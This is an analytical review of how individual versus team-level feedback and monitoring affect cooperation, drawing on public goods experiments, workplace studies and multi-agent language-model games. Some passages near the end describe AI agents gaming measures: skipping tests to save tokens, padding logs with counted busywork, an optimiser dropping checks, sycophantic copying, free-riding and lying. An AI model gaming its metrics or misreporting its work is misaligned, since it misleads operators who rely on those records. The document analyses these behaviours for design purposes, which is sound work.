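A player who knows the rules can calculate everyone's earnings from their contributions, and vice versa, so the choice of which to show should not affect a player who cares only about money and can do the arithmetic. But the two displays draw attention to different players. Everyone receives the same amount from the pot, so the player who contributes least earns the most in that round. Showing earnings instead of contributions therefore makes that player look like the winner rather than the worst teammate.

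Seeing each other's earnings can drive contributions down round after round if people imitate the highest earner. Suppose four players contribute 20, 15, 10 and 5 tokens. The one who contributed 5 earns the most, so the others copy that player and contribute 5 in the next round. If someone then contributes nothing, that player earns the most and the others copy them in turn. Fiala and Suetens mention two other possible explanations. Seeing earnings may make people think more selfishly, or make them notice how unequal the results are. Their data can't distinguish between the three explanations. They found that earnings feedback had no effect in the first round, when players knew they would see earnings but hadn't yet seen any, so the harm seems to depend on what players see during the game.

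In *Contribution and Payoff Feedback in Public Good Experiments with Punishment*, Nikiforakis had twelve groups of four play ten rounds of a public good game. After each round, players could pay to reduce a teammate's earnings. Six groups saw individual contributions and six saw individual earnings. Players who saw contributions kept giving about half of their tokens, while contributions among those who saw earnings fell steadily after round two. The difference in later rounds was significant at the 10% level, with only six groups per treatment.

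Two groups in Nikiforakis's *Feedback, punishment and cooperation in public good experiments* (2010) began with similar contributions and used similar amounts of punishment in the first two rounds. By round three, members of the group that saw contributions were giving all 20 of their tokens, while the group that saw earnings averaged 12.25. In the last round the averages were 20 and 0.5. Nikiforakis picked this pair to illustrate the difference, so it is not typical. He proposes that the format of the feedback helps determine what standard of contribution a group adopts.

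*Feedback and dynamics in public good experiments* (Bigoni and Suetens, 2012) also found lower contributions when players saw earnings. People who were inclined to contribute a lot imitated the highest contributor more often than others did, and were also keener to see individual contributions. This suggests that seeing individual contributions could help by showing these people a generous teammate to follow, which a total does not do.

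### What a list adds to the total

Many people in these games are conditional cooperators, meaning they contribute more when they expect others to contribute more, but they usually don't match their teammates fully. Neugebauer, Perote and colleagues studied groups of three over ten rounds and attribute the usual decline in contributions to people matching others with a selfish bias. Even a small bias compounds over the rounds, so if everyone starts at 10 tokens and then contributes 90% of what their teammates gave in the previous round, each person will contribute about 3.9 tokens in round ten.

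This kind of matching doesn't require individual records, because people can work out the average of the other three contributions from the total. Someone who responded only to that average would behave the same way under both of Croson's treatments. If seeing a list of individual contributions changes behaviour, people must be responding to something the average leaves out, such as the lowest contribution, the highest or the spread.

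In *Conditioning on What?*, Hartig, Irlenbusch and Kölle (2014) studied how people respond to others' contributions in a game played only once. Players were generally willing to contribute more when they saw individual contributions than when they saw only the average, especially when those contributions varied little. Teammates giving 10, 10 and 10 would therefore tend to encourage more cooperation than teammates giving 0, 10 and 20, even though the averages are equal. Most conditional cooperators were guided mainly by the average, but more people followed a low contributor's bad example than a high contributor's good one.

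These responses could make groups diverge in a repeated game. A group whose members start with similar contributions would be further encouraged to keep cooperating, while in a group with one obvious free-rider, some of the other members would stop contributing. If members saw only the total, the two groups could look the same to them. This divergence is a conjecture, because a one-shot game can't show whether such responses build up over time.

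Irlenbusch, Rilke and Walkowitz (*Designing Feedback in Voluntary Contribution Games*, 2018) ran ten-round games in which every member of a group saw only one contribution from the previous round, which was the highest, the lowest or a random one. Some players knew how the experimenters had selected it, while others saw only that "one person" had contributed this amount. Each condition had 12 groups, except one that had 10.

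| Contribution shown | Average contribution (out of 20) when players did not know the rule | Average contribution when players knew the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 13.03 | 8.76 |
| Random | 8.01 | 6.87 |
| Lowest | 3.50 | 8.00 |

Groups started at about 10 points in every condition, so the differences between conditions came from what players saw during the game. Players who saw the highest contribution without knowing the rule believed their teammates were giving 15.58 points on average, but the true average was 13.03. They gave less than they thought others were giving, as conditional cooperators usually do, but the display kept their expectations high. Among players who knew the rule, the three conditions did not differ significantly, because players allowed for seeing an extreme contribution.

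In a second experiment, each group had a fifth player, the leader, who earned money from the others' contributions and chose what they would see. Everybody knew the options. Of the 47 leaders, 35 chose to show the highest contribution, and contributions averaged about 10 whether or not the leaders revealed this choice. Irlenbusch and colleagues conclude that players guessed what the leader was doing. Showing a team its best performer may therefore raise effort only until the members realise that someone is selecting the examples.

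### Names and the chance of being checked

*Identifiability of Individual Contributions in a Threshold Public Goods Experiment* (Croson and Marks) compared three displays in a game where the group receives the public good only if contributions reach a threshold. Some players saw the total, some saw a list of contributions without names, and some saw the same list with names. The total and the named list worked about equally well, while the unnamed list led to the lowest contributions and the poorest coordination. Showing players that somebody contributed nothing, but not who it was, may be particularly unhelpful.

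Croson and Marks think names made people care about their reputation in the group. When people saw only a total, they may have concentrated on reaching the threshold together. In a threshold game, one contribution can decide whether the group reaches the threshold, and anything above it is wasted, so the ranking may not hold in an ordinary public goods game. Sell and Wilson let players track each teammate in an ordinary game and found no clear gain in average contributions.

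Sonntag and Zizzo studied the effects of making individual records more or less reliable. They assigned 180 people to groups of four and asked them to do simple letter-coding tasks online on nine working days over three weeks. Each person could complete up to 20 tasks a day, and the group shared the proceeds equally. On any day, the system had a 50% chance of replacing a person's output with a random number from 0 to 20. Everybody saw each teammate's recorded output. In the high-accountability condition, they also learned which numbers were real. In the low-accountability condition they did not, and in a third condition they could find out by paying one penny.

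People completed an average of 5.01 tasks a day under high accountability, 6.54 under low accountability and 8.26 when they could pay to check. The difference between high and low accountability was too uncertain to show that accurate records reduced effort overall, but effort fell significantly faster under high accountability, by about 0.9 tasks each day, roughly twice the rate in the other two conditions. A conditional cooperator who sees a low number may give a teammate the benefit of the doubt if the number could be random, but not if it is known to be accurate.

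The option to check worked best, even though people paid the penny to use it in only 7 of 540 cases, and never after the second day. Sonntag and Zizzo suggest that the possibility of exposure kept people working, and that because they rarely looked, they weren't discouraged by seeing others shirk. At the end, people in this condition were also more optimistic about how much their teammates had done. The game had no multiplier, so an extra task created no more value in a team than it would have alone, and results might differ where cooperation is more productive.

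Sonntag and Zizzo also describe an experiment by Corgnet and colleagues in which people could watch their teammates work. Production rose to the level achieved with individual pay when those being watched knew about it, but was as low as with no monitoring when they didn't. Awareness of possible monitoring seems to matter in both experiments, but only the later one suggests that checks can be rare.

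Seeing even a group total can discourage cooperation. In *Information defaults in repeated public good provision*, Liu, Sonntag and Zizzo (2020) let players in 60 groups of four choose whether to see their group's total and average contribution. Cooperation declined more slowly when the default was not to see this information, whether players could see it for free, had to pay to see it or were paid to see it. Almost everyone chose to see it when it was free, so a lack of information alone can't explain the slower decline. Liu and colleagues attribute it to players' beliefs about how much others were contributing.

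### When players can act on what they see

Croson concluded that her results reject Alchian and Demsetz's claim that individual monitoring reduces shirking. But her experiment had no monitor with power over pay and jobs, which is the most important part of their claim. Her players could respond to a free-rider only by contributing less, so the experiment isolates the effect of peer feedback. An overseer who uses individual signals to reward and punish might get quite different results.

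Experiments in which players can fine one another come closer to Alchian and Demsetz's proposal, because individual records let players target the free-rider. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) compared games with and without punishment across 360 conditions and 7,100 people. The experiments varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, length and whether players could chat. Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players could give.

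Higher contributions did not generally make groups better off, because each punishment costs both the punisher and the target. On a scale where 0 is the outcome if nobody contributes and 1 is the outcome if everybody contributes everything, punishment lowered the average from 0.71 to 0.63. The effect varied greatly between settings. In a second set of games, designed to check the first results, punishment at the extremes lowered the outcome from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. An overseer who moves a bonus from one member to another would avoid some of this loss, because the money stays in the team.

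Whether players could communicate was by far the best predictor of how well punishment worked. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could chat, and this benefit was smaller when they could see one another's earnings and punishments. Alsobay and colleagues suggest this may be because people lose the will to enforce a norm when they see free-riders earning more, or because they fear retaliation. The results also show that generalising from a single design is risky. The researchers asked 553 people, including 53 academics, to predict the outcomes of new games, and none of them did better than a statistical model fitted to the earlier games.

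### Which findings might apply to AI agents

Several of the proposed mechanisms depend on human motives, such as concern for reputation, dislike of inequality or discouragement at seeing others shirk. A language-model agent may imitate these reactions because it learned from human writing, or it may behave differently. Experimenters can run the same games with AI players to find out whether a list of contributions affects a group of agents as it affected Croson's students.

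Operators can more easily turn the findings about format into checks. People respond differently to a sorted list, a named list and a table of rewards, even when the three contain nearly the same information. An operator chooses among similar formats when writing a team's scores into the text that its agents read. If a table ranks the billing team's agents by how few tokens they used, a reviewer that saved tokens by skipping the tests may come first. Such a table resembles a display of earnings more than one of contributions, even if the operator meant it to record efficiency.

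Communication is a larger difference between the two settings. Players in the games in Fiala and Suetens's meta-study could not communicate, but agents in a working team exchange messages all the time. The coder can ask the reviewer why it ran no tests, and the reviewer can explain that the test server was down. Such explanations might prevent the misunderstandings that make conditional cooperators stop contributing, or they might give a free-riding agent an excuse.

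AI teams also make it much easier to settle the question that Croson's experiment, with six groups per treatment, left open. An experimenter can run hundreds of separate teams under each kind of feedback and lower one agent's contribution to see whether the others follow. The experimenter can also restart teams from identical conditions as often as needed, because agents with an empty context, unlike people, don't remember earlier games.

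## Studies of people at work under individual and group monitoring

People often work less hard on a joint task than on the same task alone, even when no money depends on the result. Psychologists call this social loafing. In a typical experiment, people pull a rope or shout as loudly as they can, sometimes alone and sometimes in a group, where the experimenter records only the total. Karau and Williams pooled 78 studies in a 1993 meta-analysis and found loafing across many kinds of tasks and people. People loafed less when someone could identify and evaluate each member's output, and this was one of the strongest influences on loafing.

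Output is identifiable if someone can trace it to the person who produced it, whether or not that person is rewarded or penalized for it. For example, a dial can show how hard someone pulls a rope even if they earn nothing extra for pulling harder. In Holmström's free-rider model, identifiability alone does not change effort, because workers consider only their pay and the burden of the work. If identifiability alone does affect effort in practice, an overseer could get some of the benefit of individual monitoring without changing anyone's reward.

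### Who gains and who loses from monitoring

Aiello and Kolb (1995) used a task closer to office work. Participants entered data alone, alongside people they didn't interact with, or as members of a cohesive group. Some were monitored electronically as individuals, some as a group, and some not at all. Highly skilled people keyed more entries when monitored than when not, and low-skilled people keyed fewer. This fits social facilitation, in which an audience tends to improve people's performance on things they do well and impair it on things they find hard. People under group monitoring showed no sign of loafing, which is surprising given the research on loafing. Unmonitored workers and members of cohesive groups felt the least stress.

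If monitoring speeds up skilled workers and slows down unskilled ones, average output can stay the same even when both effects are large. Suppose half of the workers key 120 entries an hour and half key 80, and monitoring moves them to 130 and 70. The average stays at 100, but the standard deviation rises from 20 to 30. If the overseer draws teams of four at random, the standard deviation of team averages rises from 10 to 15. If every team instead has two skilled and two unskilled members, the spread increases only within teams, and team totals don't change.

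A recent field study found the opposite. George Mason University's *Are salespeople more effective when they're being monitored?* (2025) describes a study by Bellos, Greenwood and two colleagues of salespeople at a Chinese company that supplies baby products to small shops. In 2019 the company gave its salespeople phones with GPS and told them it would track their visits. A technical glitch delayed some of the phones, so the researchers could compare monitored and unmonitored staff over the same period. Monitored salespeople visited more shops and stayed longer, and the value of goods sold rose by about 4.75%.

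The gain came from people who had been selling little, while the best performers' sales fell. *Is IT That You Can't Learn, Or You Won't Learn?* reports that the weaker salespeople improved mainly by working harder, not by getting better at the job. The strongest also made more visits, but they abandoned routines that had worked well and spread themselves over less profitable clients. Some of this pattern would appear without monitoring, because people tend to move back towards the average after an unusually good or bad period. The comparison with unmonitored staff should remove most of that effect.

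In the earlier example, a change of this kind might move the workers from 120 and 80 to 115 and 90. The average would rise only from 100 to 102.5, but the standard deviation would fall from 20 to 12.5. So individual monitoring can either widen or narrow the gap between strong and weak workers. Which one happens probably depends on whether the weak workers are behind for a reason that more effort can fix, such as visiting too few shops, or one that it can't, such as typing slowly.

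The measures also differed. The number of entries keyed covers nearly all the output of a data-entry job, so a skilled typist has to produce more to look good. GPS records visits rather than sales, so a top seller can look good by making visits that bring in very little.

### When colleagues do the watching

Kandel and Lazear proposed in 1992 that pressure from colleagues could stop free-riding in teams that share their output, because workers who produce less than the group average feel shame. A simple version of this idea can be applied to the earlier example of four agents who split their output equally. Each agent there stops at an effort of 0.25 because it receives only a quarter of what it adds. Suppose each unit of effort below the teammates' average also lowers an agent's payoff by p through shame, and each unit above it raises the payoff by p through pride. The agent then works until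 its marginal cost reaches 0.25 + p, so a p of 0.75 restores the efficient effort of 1. If all the agents work equally hard, none falls below the average, so shame doesn't reduce the team's payoff.

*Peer Pressure and Moral Hazard in Teams* (Corgnet, Hernán-González and Rassenti, 2015) tested this idea with 246 students in a virtual workplace. For an hour and 40 minutes, the students could add up tables of 36 numbers or browse the internet. A correct table was worth 40 cents and a wrong answer cost 20. Under individual pay, each person kept what they earned. Under team pay, ten people split the total, so a correct table earned the person who solved it only 4 cents.

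In two further conditions, people on team pay could open a screen that showed what each teammate was doing and had produced so far. In one condition, an eye symbol appeared on a person's screen whenever someone was watching them. In the other, people could not tell when they were being watched. People did not know who their teammates were and could not talk to them or fine them.

| Arrangement | Tables solved per 20 minutes, less a deduction for errors | Share of time on the internet |
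|---|---|---|
| Individual pay | 4.2 | 11.9% |
| Team pay | 2.8 | 28.5% |
| Team pay, visible peer monitoring | 4.1 | 13.1% |
| Team pay, invisible peer monitoring | 3.0 | 19.8% |

Team pay cut output by a third. Visible monitoring restored nearly all of the lost output, even though people still earned 4 cents for each table they solved. People spent only 4.4% of their time watching others, but most watchers chose to view everyone at once, so the average person was watched 22.4% of the time. People were less likely to switch from work to the internet in the five minutes after someone had watched them.

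Invisible monitoring gave people the same information about their teammates but had little effect on output. Since seeing who was contributing wasn't enough to make people work, they apparently worked because they knew others could see them. Kandel and Lazear's account predicts this, because in it people feel shame only when others can observe them.

The evidence for that last step is weaker than it looks in the table. The two monitoring conditions had only six teams each, and the difference in output between them has a p-value of 0.054 on one test and 0.099 on another. The gain from visible monitoring over team pay alone is better supported, with p-values of 0.019 and 0.049. The eye symbol might also have worked as a reminder to get back to the task rather than through shame, and the data on output and browsing time can't separate the two explanations.

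Peers can also change how much teams differ from one another. Falk and Ichino (2006), in *Clean Evidence on Peer Effects*, paid people a fixed amount to put letters into envelopes, either alone or with another person working in the same room. People in pairs produced more on average, and output varied less within pairs than between them. The least productive workers responded most to their partner.

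Correlation of this kind usually makes team results less predictable, but if slow workers speed up to match their partners, workers also become more alike, which has the opposite effect. If individual output has a variance of 100 when people work independently, the average of a pair has a variance of 50. A correlation of 0.3 alone would raise that to 65. But if the slow workers' catching up also cuts the individual variance to 70, the pair average has a variance of 45.5, which is below the original 50. Whether peer effects make team results vary more therefore depends on whether they mainly speed up slow workers or also slow down fast ones.

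### Monitoring and pay in real workplaces

*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and found that it increases stress. An earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, specifically found that monitoring without an explicit purpose did not increase performance. Workers also had better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. An average effect near zero could mean that monitoring has little effect on anybody, or that gains for some workers offset losses for others, as in the data-entry experiment. A pooled average can't distinguish between these two explanations.

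*The Invisible Eye?*, by contrast, reports two field studies of electronic monitoring, one of which found better call quality when managers assessed employees more often. That finding is about how often managers monitor, not whether they monitor at all, and managers who assess people more often may also coach them more.

Neither body of evidence compares individual with aggregate monitoring of teams. Brahm, Feylessoufi and Singer, in *The impact of formal incentives on teams*, looked for clean field evidence on monitoring in teams and found none. They studied a similar situation, the restocking of drinks in about 175 supermarkets in Santiago, Chile. Small shops had one restocker, so the shop's sales reflected that person's work. Large shops had four or more, and nobody could attribute the sales to individual restockers.

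Two drinks companies with separate restockers served these shops. One used performance pay and close monitoring throughout. The other paid a fixed wage and monitored weakly in 2011, but had copied its rival's system by 2014. Restockers who worked alone were about 19% less productive under the weak system than under the strong one, while in large teams there was no difference. Field experiments on team pay alone have found similarly small effects. Brahm and colleagues cite three that compared it with fixed wages; one found a 3% gain and the other two found none.

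Brahm and colleagues reject free-riding as an explanation for the missing effect. They looked at shops with two restockers on separate shifts, who rarely met but still benefited from each other's work, for example by inheriting a tidy storeroom. They concluded from these shops that each worker's effort made the other's more productive, which gave people on team pay a selfish reason to work. Teams on fixed wages kept up because their members worked for one another's sake, out of peer pressure, loyalty or reciprocity. Brahm and colleagues estimate that this motive added about 17 percentage points more to effort under the weak system than under the strong one.

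That figure is what the model leaves unexplained after accounting for pay, free-riding and the way efforts combine, so an error in modelling any of these would distort it. Pay and monitoring also changed together, so the study can't show what monitoring contributed. The study is still evidence against assuming that a team without individual measurement or bonuses will shirk.

Peer monitoring may also need the right kind of pay to work. Welbourne (1996), in *Effects of Individual and Team Monitoring on Employee Performance*, studied a firm where some employees had gainsharing, a bonus for meeting joint targets, and others had ordinary merit pay. She uses "individual monitoring" to mean how much an employee watches or advises colleagues, and "team monitoring" to mean how much of this the employee is exposed to.

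Employees who observed their colleagues more received better appraisals under both pay systems. Employees in teams whose members gave one another a lot of advice received better appraisals and made more suggestions under gainsharing, but received worse appraisals and made fewer suggestions under merit pay. Welbourne had predicted this difference. Without a shared goal, colleagues may push a person in directions that the supervisor doesn't want. The link between observation and appraisals is harder to interpret, because good workers may pay more attention to what goes on around them.

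### Showing workers the numbers

An overseer who has individual records must still decide whether to show them to the team. *The Performance Effects of Giving Front-Line Employees Direct Access to Performance Data* (Bernstein and Li, 2026) tested the effect of doing so at a large American gas utility. Sensors in the mechanics' trucks, computers and handheld devices already produced three daily measures of how each mechanic spent the day, but only supervisors could see them. The researchers gave mechanics at four work centres access to their own and their teammates' figures, and compared them with mechanics at seven other centres, where only supervisors still had access.

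Nonproductive time fell by 11% relative to the comparison group. Time on revenue-earning work hardly changed, because much of the freed time went to whatever other activity was most convenient. Mechanics talked more about not wanting to stand out than about doing more productive work, and one said the data led people to "conform, not excel". A wish not to stand out would bring the worst records closer to the rest but give the best workers no reason to improve. The effect was larger among mechanics who felt little support from their supervisors, and among those who cared more about outside rewards than about the work itself. It was not clearly larger among mechanics inclined to compare themselves with others, so Bernstein and Li doubt that access to teammates' figures alone explains the improvement. The study covered only eleven work centres, so local events at one or two could account for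 part of the difference.

Many of Croson's players stopped contributing when they saw individual contributions, but seeing idle colleagues didn't encourage the mechanics to idle too. This may be because the mechanics had a supervisor who could see the same figures and act on them, whereas Croson's players saw no names and answered to nobody.

Showing teams more feedback can also make them perform worse. *Evaluating the effect of displaying team vs. individual metrics on team performance*, a dissertation, reports an experiment in which teams of three ran errands in a virtual shopping mall while a display showed individual scores, team scores or both. Teams finished with more time to spare when they saw only team scores than when they saw both. Teams whose members mostly stayed together also collected items more slowly and were more frustrated with individual scores than with team scores. Walton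 and Gilbert (2020), in *The Effect of Feedback Type on Perception of Performance*, give the sample as 117 people in 39 teams. They recommend showing only one kind of score, because people judged their own and their team's performance correctly when they saw just one.

These findings are modest. The dissertation tested many outcomes, some of which would differ by chance, and the teams chose whether to stay together. Running errands faster also doesn't necessarily mean running them better. Still, the results are consistent with the possibility that following a second set of numbers takes more attention than it is worth.

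Showing a team even one well-chosen measure of its work can lower its performance. Carnegie Mellon University's *Real-Time Feedback on Metrics of Collaborative Processes Failed to Boost Performance* summarises two experiments from 2026, led by Chase McDonald, in which teams of four carried out an online search-and-rescue task. In the first, some teams saw live indicators of their effort, their use of members' skills and their coordination. They changed how they worked but did no better than teams without the display. In the second, the researchers showed only overall effort, because earlier work had linked it most strongly to performance. The teams concentrated on effort, neglected coordination and performed worse than teams that saw no feedback.

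This is the strongest warning in the workplace literature against turning a good diagnostic measure into a target. Effort predicted success when it was not displayed, presumably because teams that were working well also worked hard. Once it was displayed, a team could raise its effort without working well. The measure covered the whole team, so aggregate feedback does not prevent this problem.

### Which mechanisms could apply to AI agents

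Much of this evidence depends on how people feel about being watched. Stress and dislike of surveillance have no evident counterpart in language-model agents. The audience effect that may have slowed Aiello and Kolb's weaker typists therefore gives no reason to expect that logging will slow a weak model. Greenwood and Bellos worry that star salespeople who resent tracking will leave, but the operator of the billing team can log every tool call without the risk that the coder will quit.

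Many of the benefits of monitoring people come from pride, shame and fear of dismissal, and it is just as doubtful that these apply to agents. An operator can replace the model behind the reviewer, but an agent that starts each ticket with an empty context has no job to protect. It might still imitate people who behave better when observed if it is told that the coder is watching, but that could change with the wording of the prompt or the next model version. Both the drawbacks of monitoring and the benefits of simply knowing about it are therefore probably smaller for agents than the human studies suggest.

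Skill differences carry over to AI agents much better. A team may combine an expensive model with cheaper ones, and a rule that helps one can hurt another. Suppose the billing team's operator starts requiring ten checks on every patch. A cheap reviewer that used to skip checks may now catch more bugs, like the salespeople who began visiting more shops, but only if it can recognise a bug. A strong reviewer that used to go straight to the risky part of the code may spread its work over ten trivial tests and miss the bug, much as the best salespeople diluted their efforts. The team average could stay the same despite both changes, so the operator would need to compare results separately for each model.

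Gaming the measure carries over to AI agents most directly, because it requires no feelings. Training and automatic prompt optimisation keep whatever raises the score. Malenfant's optimiser, for example, raised team success while almost eliminating the checks that the game was about. The gas mechanics offer a subtler case. If an operator penalises a reviewer agent for idle steps, the agent's easiest response is to fill them with something the log counts as work, such as reopening files it has already read.

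## Games in which language-model agents see individual or total contributions

The closest AI-agent counterpart to Croson's experiment is the set of 108 public goods games in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*. Yueqing Hu and colleagues had groups of ten agents play for ten rounds. In half of the games, each agent saw every member's contribution from the previous round, and in the other half it saw only the group's average. The language-model agents in each game all ran on the same model, either GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3.

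Some groups also included one or two "anchoring agents", simple programs that contributed all their wealth every round. The instructions told some groups that the game would last exactly ten rounds and others that it would continue indefinitely.

### Every contribution or only the average

In the baseline groups, which had no anchoring agents and saw only the average, contributions typically started at about 55% of each agent's wealth and fell by 3.1 percentage points a round. At that rate, they would fall to about 27% by round ten. Showing individual contributions raised the trend by 3.1 points a round, cancelling the decline. Adding one anchoring agent had a similar effect (2.9 points a round), and adding two had a larger one (4.3 points).

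Averaged over ten rounds, the effect of showing individual contributions is about 14 percentage points, more than twice the 6 points that Fiala and Suetens estimated for people. But the evidence is weaker than one would expect from 108 games. Hu and colleagues used a statistical model in which every factor can interact with every other, with DeepSeek-V3 as the reference. If they coded the factors in the usual way, the figure of 3.1 describes only DeepSeek groups with no anchoring agents and one of the two sets of instructions about length, a comparison of three games with three others. The model also gives each game its own starting level but not its own trend, so the reported p-value of below 0.001 is too low, for the same reason as Croson's p-values.

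The agents also predicted each round what share of their wealth the others would contribute. Hu and colleagues used these predictions to split every contribution into three parts:

contribution = others' actual average + belief error + strategic deviation.

The belief error is the agent's prediction minus the others' actual average contribution. The strategic deviation is the agent's own contribution minus its prediction. If the others contribute 60% on average, and an agent predicts 55% but contributes 45%, its belief error is −5 points because it underestimated its teammates. Its strategic deviation is −10 points because it gave less than it expected them to give.

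Two anchoring agents made both parts more negative, by 5.0 and 4.1 points. Contributions still rose because the others' average was higher. Some of the apparent pessimism may have arisen because agents predicted what a typical teammate would do and overlooked the two fixed contributors, and so underestimated the average. The negative strategic deviation resembles the selfish bias of human conditional cooperators.

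GPT-4.1 behaved differently when individual contributions were visible and the group had two anchoring agents, contributing more than it expected the others to. Hu and colleagues call this a "chameleon effect" and attribute it to sycophancy, trained models' tendency to produce whatever seems likely to win approval. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4.1 copied the anchoring agents, which contributed everything in every round. Agents could identify these full contributors from a list of individual contributions, but not from an average. Bigoni and Suetens found that some people also imitate the highest contributor.

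After round ten, each agent played one more round with "9 new strangers", none of them anchoring agents. It kept only a summary of its beliefs from the earlier game. Agents from groups with anchoring agents gave no more than agents from groups without them. Contributions depended much more on the model. Gemini remained generous, DeepSeek gave about 4 of its 10 tokens, and GPT-4.1 gave very little.

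Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied with their surroundings without adopting a norm. But playing a game does not change a model's weights, so a norm could have carried over only through the summary. The results for GPT-4.1 also fit poorly with the idea that it cooperates only under scrutiny. Agents that had experienced both visible contributions and two anchoring agents gave the strangers, who knew nothing about them, an estimated 2.1 tokens more than the separate effects of the two conditions would predict.

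These games provide little evidence on whether individual feedback makes groups diverge. Hu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Repeated games under the same conditions therefore tend to play out similarly, and the researchers ran only three for each combination. Pooling the spread within the 18 combinations for each type of feedback would give a usable test, but any difference would still be weak evidence about agents that run at ordinary temperatures. All three models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may respond differently.

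### When visibility spreads low contributions

In a second experiment, agents contributed much less when they could see each other's individual contributions. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari had ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, play 20 rounds at a temperature of 0.7. Each agent saw its own history, the total in the pool and how far that total fell short of the maximum. The researchers added links that each let one agent see another's past contributions. They tested seven numbers of links, from zero, where agents had only aggregate information about the others, to all 90, where every agent saw every other agent's contributions. They ran 12 games at each level.

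Group welfare, the discounted sum of everyone's payoffs, fell from 9,299 with no links to 5,514 with all links. In one round, ten agents who contribute a total of S tokens together earn 200 + 4S. The welfare figures therefore correspond to average contributions of about 13 and 6 of the 20 tokens each agent has per round, with early rounds weighted slightly more. The reported effect size implies that a randomly chosen game with totals only had higher welfare than a randomly chosen game with full visibility about 92% of the time.

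Ilami and Heydari also checked whether agents were responding to what they saw. With its own last contribution held constant, an agent gave 0.38 tokens more for each extra token in the average contribution of the teammates it could see. The contributions of teammates it could not see had almost no association with what it gave. This is direct evidence that peer feedback makes teammates' behaviour move together. In this model, peer feedback mostly spread low contributions, though in principle it could spread generosity as easily as free-riding.

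Individual information raised welfare when agents had to guess numbers that added up to a hidden target, and when one agent's discovery could help everyone, but lowered it when agents had to avoid crowding into the same bar. Ilami and Heydari conclude that an operator should first ask what behaviour greater visibility would amplify.

Their comparison of network shapes is one of the few to measure how much groups differed from one another. Each group had 40 links, arranged in one of four ways. The table converts the results for the public goods game into contributions, and the standard errors into standard deviations between games.

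| Who sees whom | Average contribution (out of 20) | Standard deviation between games |
|---|---|---|
| A few agents have many links | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| Every agent has the same number of links | 12.1 | 3.3 |
| Links mix the whole group | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Two tight clusters joined by a bridge | 7.1 | 3.7 |

The first two arrangements have nearly the same average, but the variance between games is almost four times as large in the second. This is the pattern Croson described, and here the arrangements differ only in who sees whom. With 12 games per arrangement, a ratio that large would be statistically significant if it were the only comparison. But it is one of six possible pairs, so it could still be due to chance.

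The differences were larger in a version of the game where contributions paid nothing until the group had accumulated 800 tokens. In that version, results varied more between games with equal links than between games with a few well-connected agents, with a variance more than 20 times as high. A threshold magnifies small differences because a group that reaches it one round later loses a whole payment of 400 tokens. With randomly placed links, the standard error in this game also roughly quadrupled at intermediate numbers of links, which implies about 16 times the variance. Some of that increase may come from differences between the random networks.

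Ilami and Heydari did not test whether the variance differs between full visibility and totals only, the comparison closest to Croson's. They also used only one small model, whose replies contained just a number and a reason of up to 12 words.

The choice of model could explain why visibility helped in one experiment and hurt in the other. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds in which everyone saw all the contributions and payoffs, under identities that changed every round. Agents could also join an institution whose members rewarded and punished one another. With the same information and rules, Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens out of 20, while o1-mini, an early reasoning model, contributed 5.4. In 69% of cases, o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer, which the paper defines as free-riding. Individual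 records and the power to punish were evidently not enough to make o1-mini contribute much.

Hu and colleagues' experiments also used different payoffs and prompts than Ilami and Heydari's, so neither result shows how visibility affects AI agents in general.

### Seeing what neighbours own

Averages can also hide changes in how games end. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) built a game in which 20 agents running on GPT-5 mini develop industry, build military power and attack their neighbours. Industry and military power deplete a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out. The agents' instructions included the false claim that green production could regenerate the biosphere. In 48 of 96 exploratory runs, agents could see what their neighbours owned.

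The average survival rate was 0.55 whether or not agents could see their neighbours' holdings, but attacks nearly tripled when they could. An attacker wins only if it has more military power than its target, so seeing holdings helps it find weak targets. The remaining share of the biosphere also rose, from 3.5% to 22.6%. Without the information, 39 of the 48 runs ended with the biosphere exhausted. With it, about twice as many runs ended with several agents coexisting, and some ended with one agent dominating the others.

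The survival rate evidently counts agents that no attacker had eliminated by the time the biosphere ran out, which makes the equal rates less surprising. If it counted everyone in an extinct group as dead, it could not have exceeded 19% in the runs without neighbour information, because only 9 of those 48 runs avoided extinction. An operator who looked only at the survival rate would miss both the extra fighting and the fall in extinctions.

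Each setting was run once, and the runs differed in their starting biospheres and communication rules, so the variety of endings is not a clean measure of between-team variance. The information was about resources, which is closer to showing earnings than contributions.

Bhandary and colleagues showed agents whether each neighbour had kept to its past declarations. This individual record raised the share of the biosphere remaining from 40% to 54% when the instructions did not mention lying, and from 46% to 61% when they allowed it. Agents also depleted the biosphere more slowly when they saw how much of it was left, which is an aggregate signal. The effect of individual information therefore depended on whether it revealed a neighbour's weakness or its reliability.

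### Groups that see only a count

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied groups in which every agent sees only how many members cooperated in the previous round. They asked three models to write strategies in words and then turn them into code. Half of the prompts used words such as "altruistic" to ask for a strategy that put the group first, and the other half asked for one that put the agent first. The resulting programs played 20-round games in groups of 4 to 256, which takes far less computation than calling a model for every move.

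Agents could react to one another when they saw only a count of contributors. In the public goods game, where each agent either contributes or does not, the group-minded strategies from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite behaved most like a rule of cooperating only if all three teammates had cooperated in the previous round. Those from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini were closer to cooperating if at least one teammate had. A single defection in a group of four permanently ends cooperation under the first rule, while under the second it survives as long as enough members keep cooperating. For Claude and GPT, welfare collapsed when the share of group-minded strategies was around 40%.

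Tipping points like this could make groups diverge even under aggregate monitoring, because two groups with nearly the same members can fall on opposite sides of the tipping point. Willis and colleagues played 200 games for each mix of strategies, enough to measure this divergence well, but they report average welfare rather than its spread.

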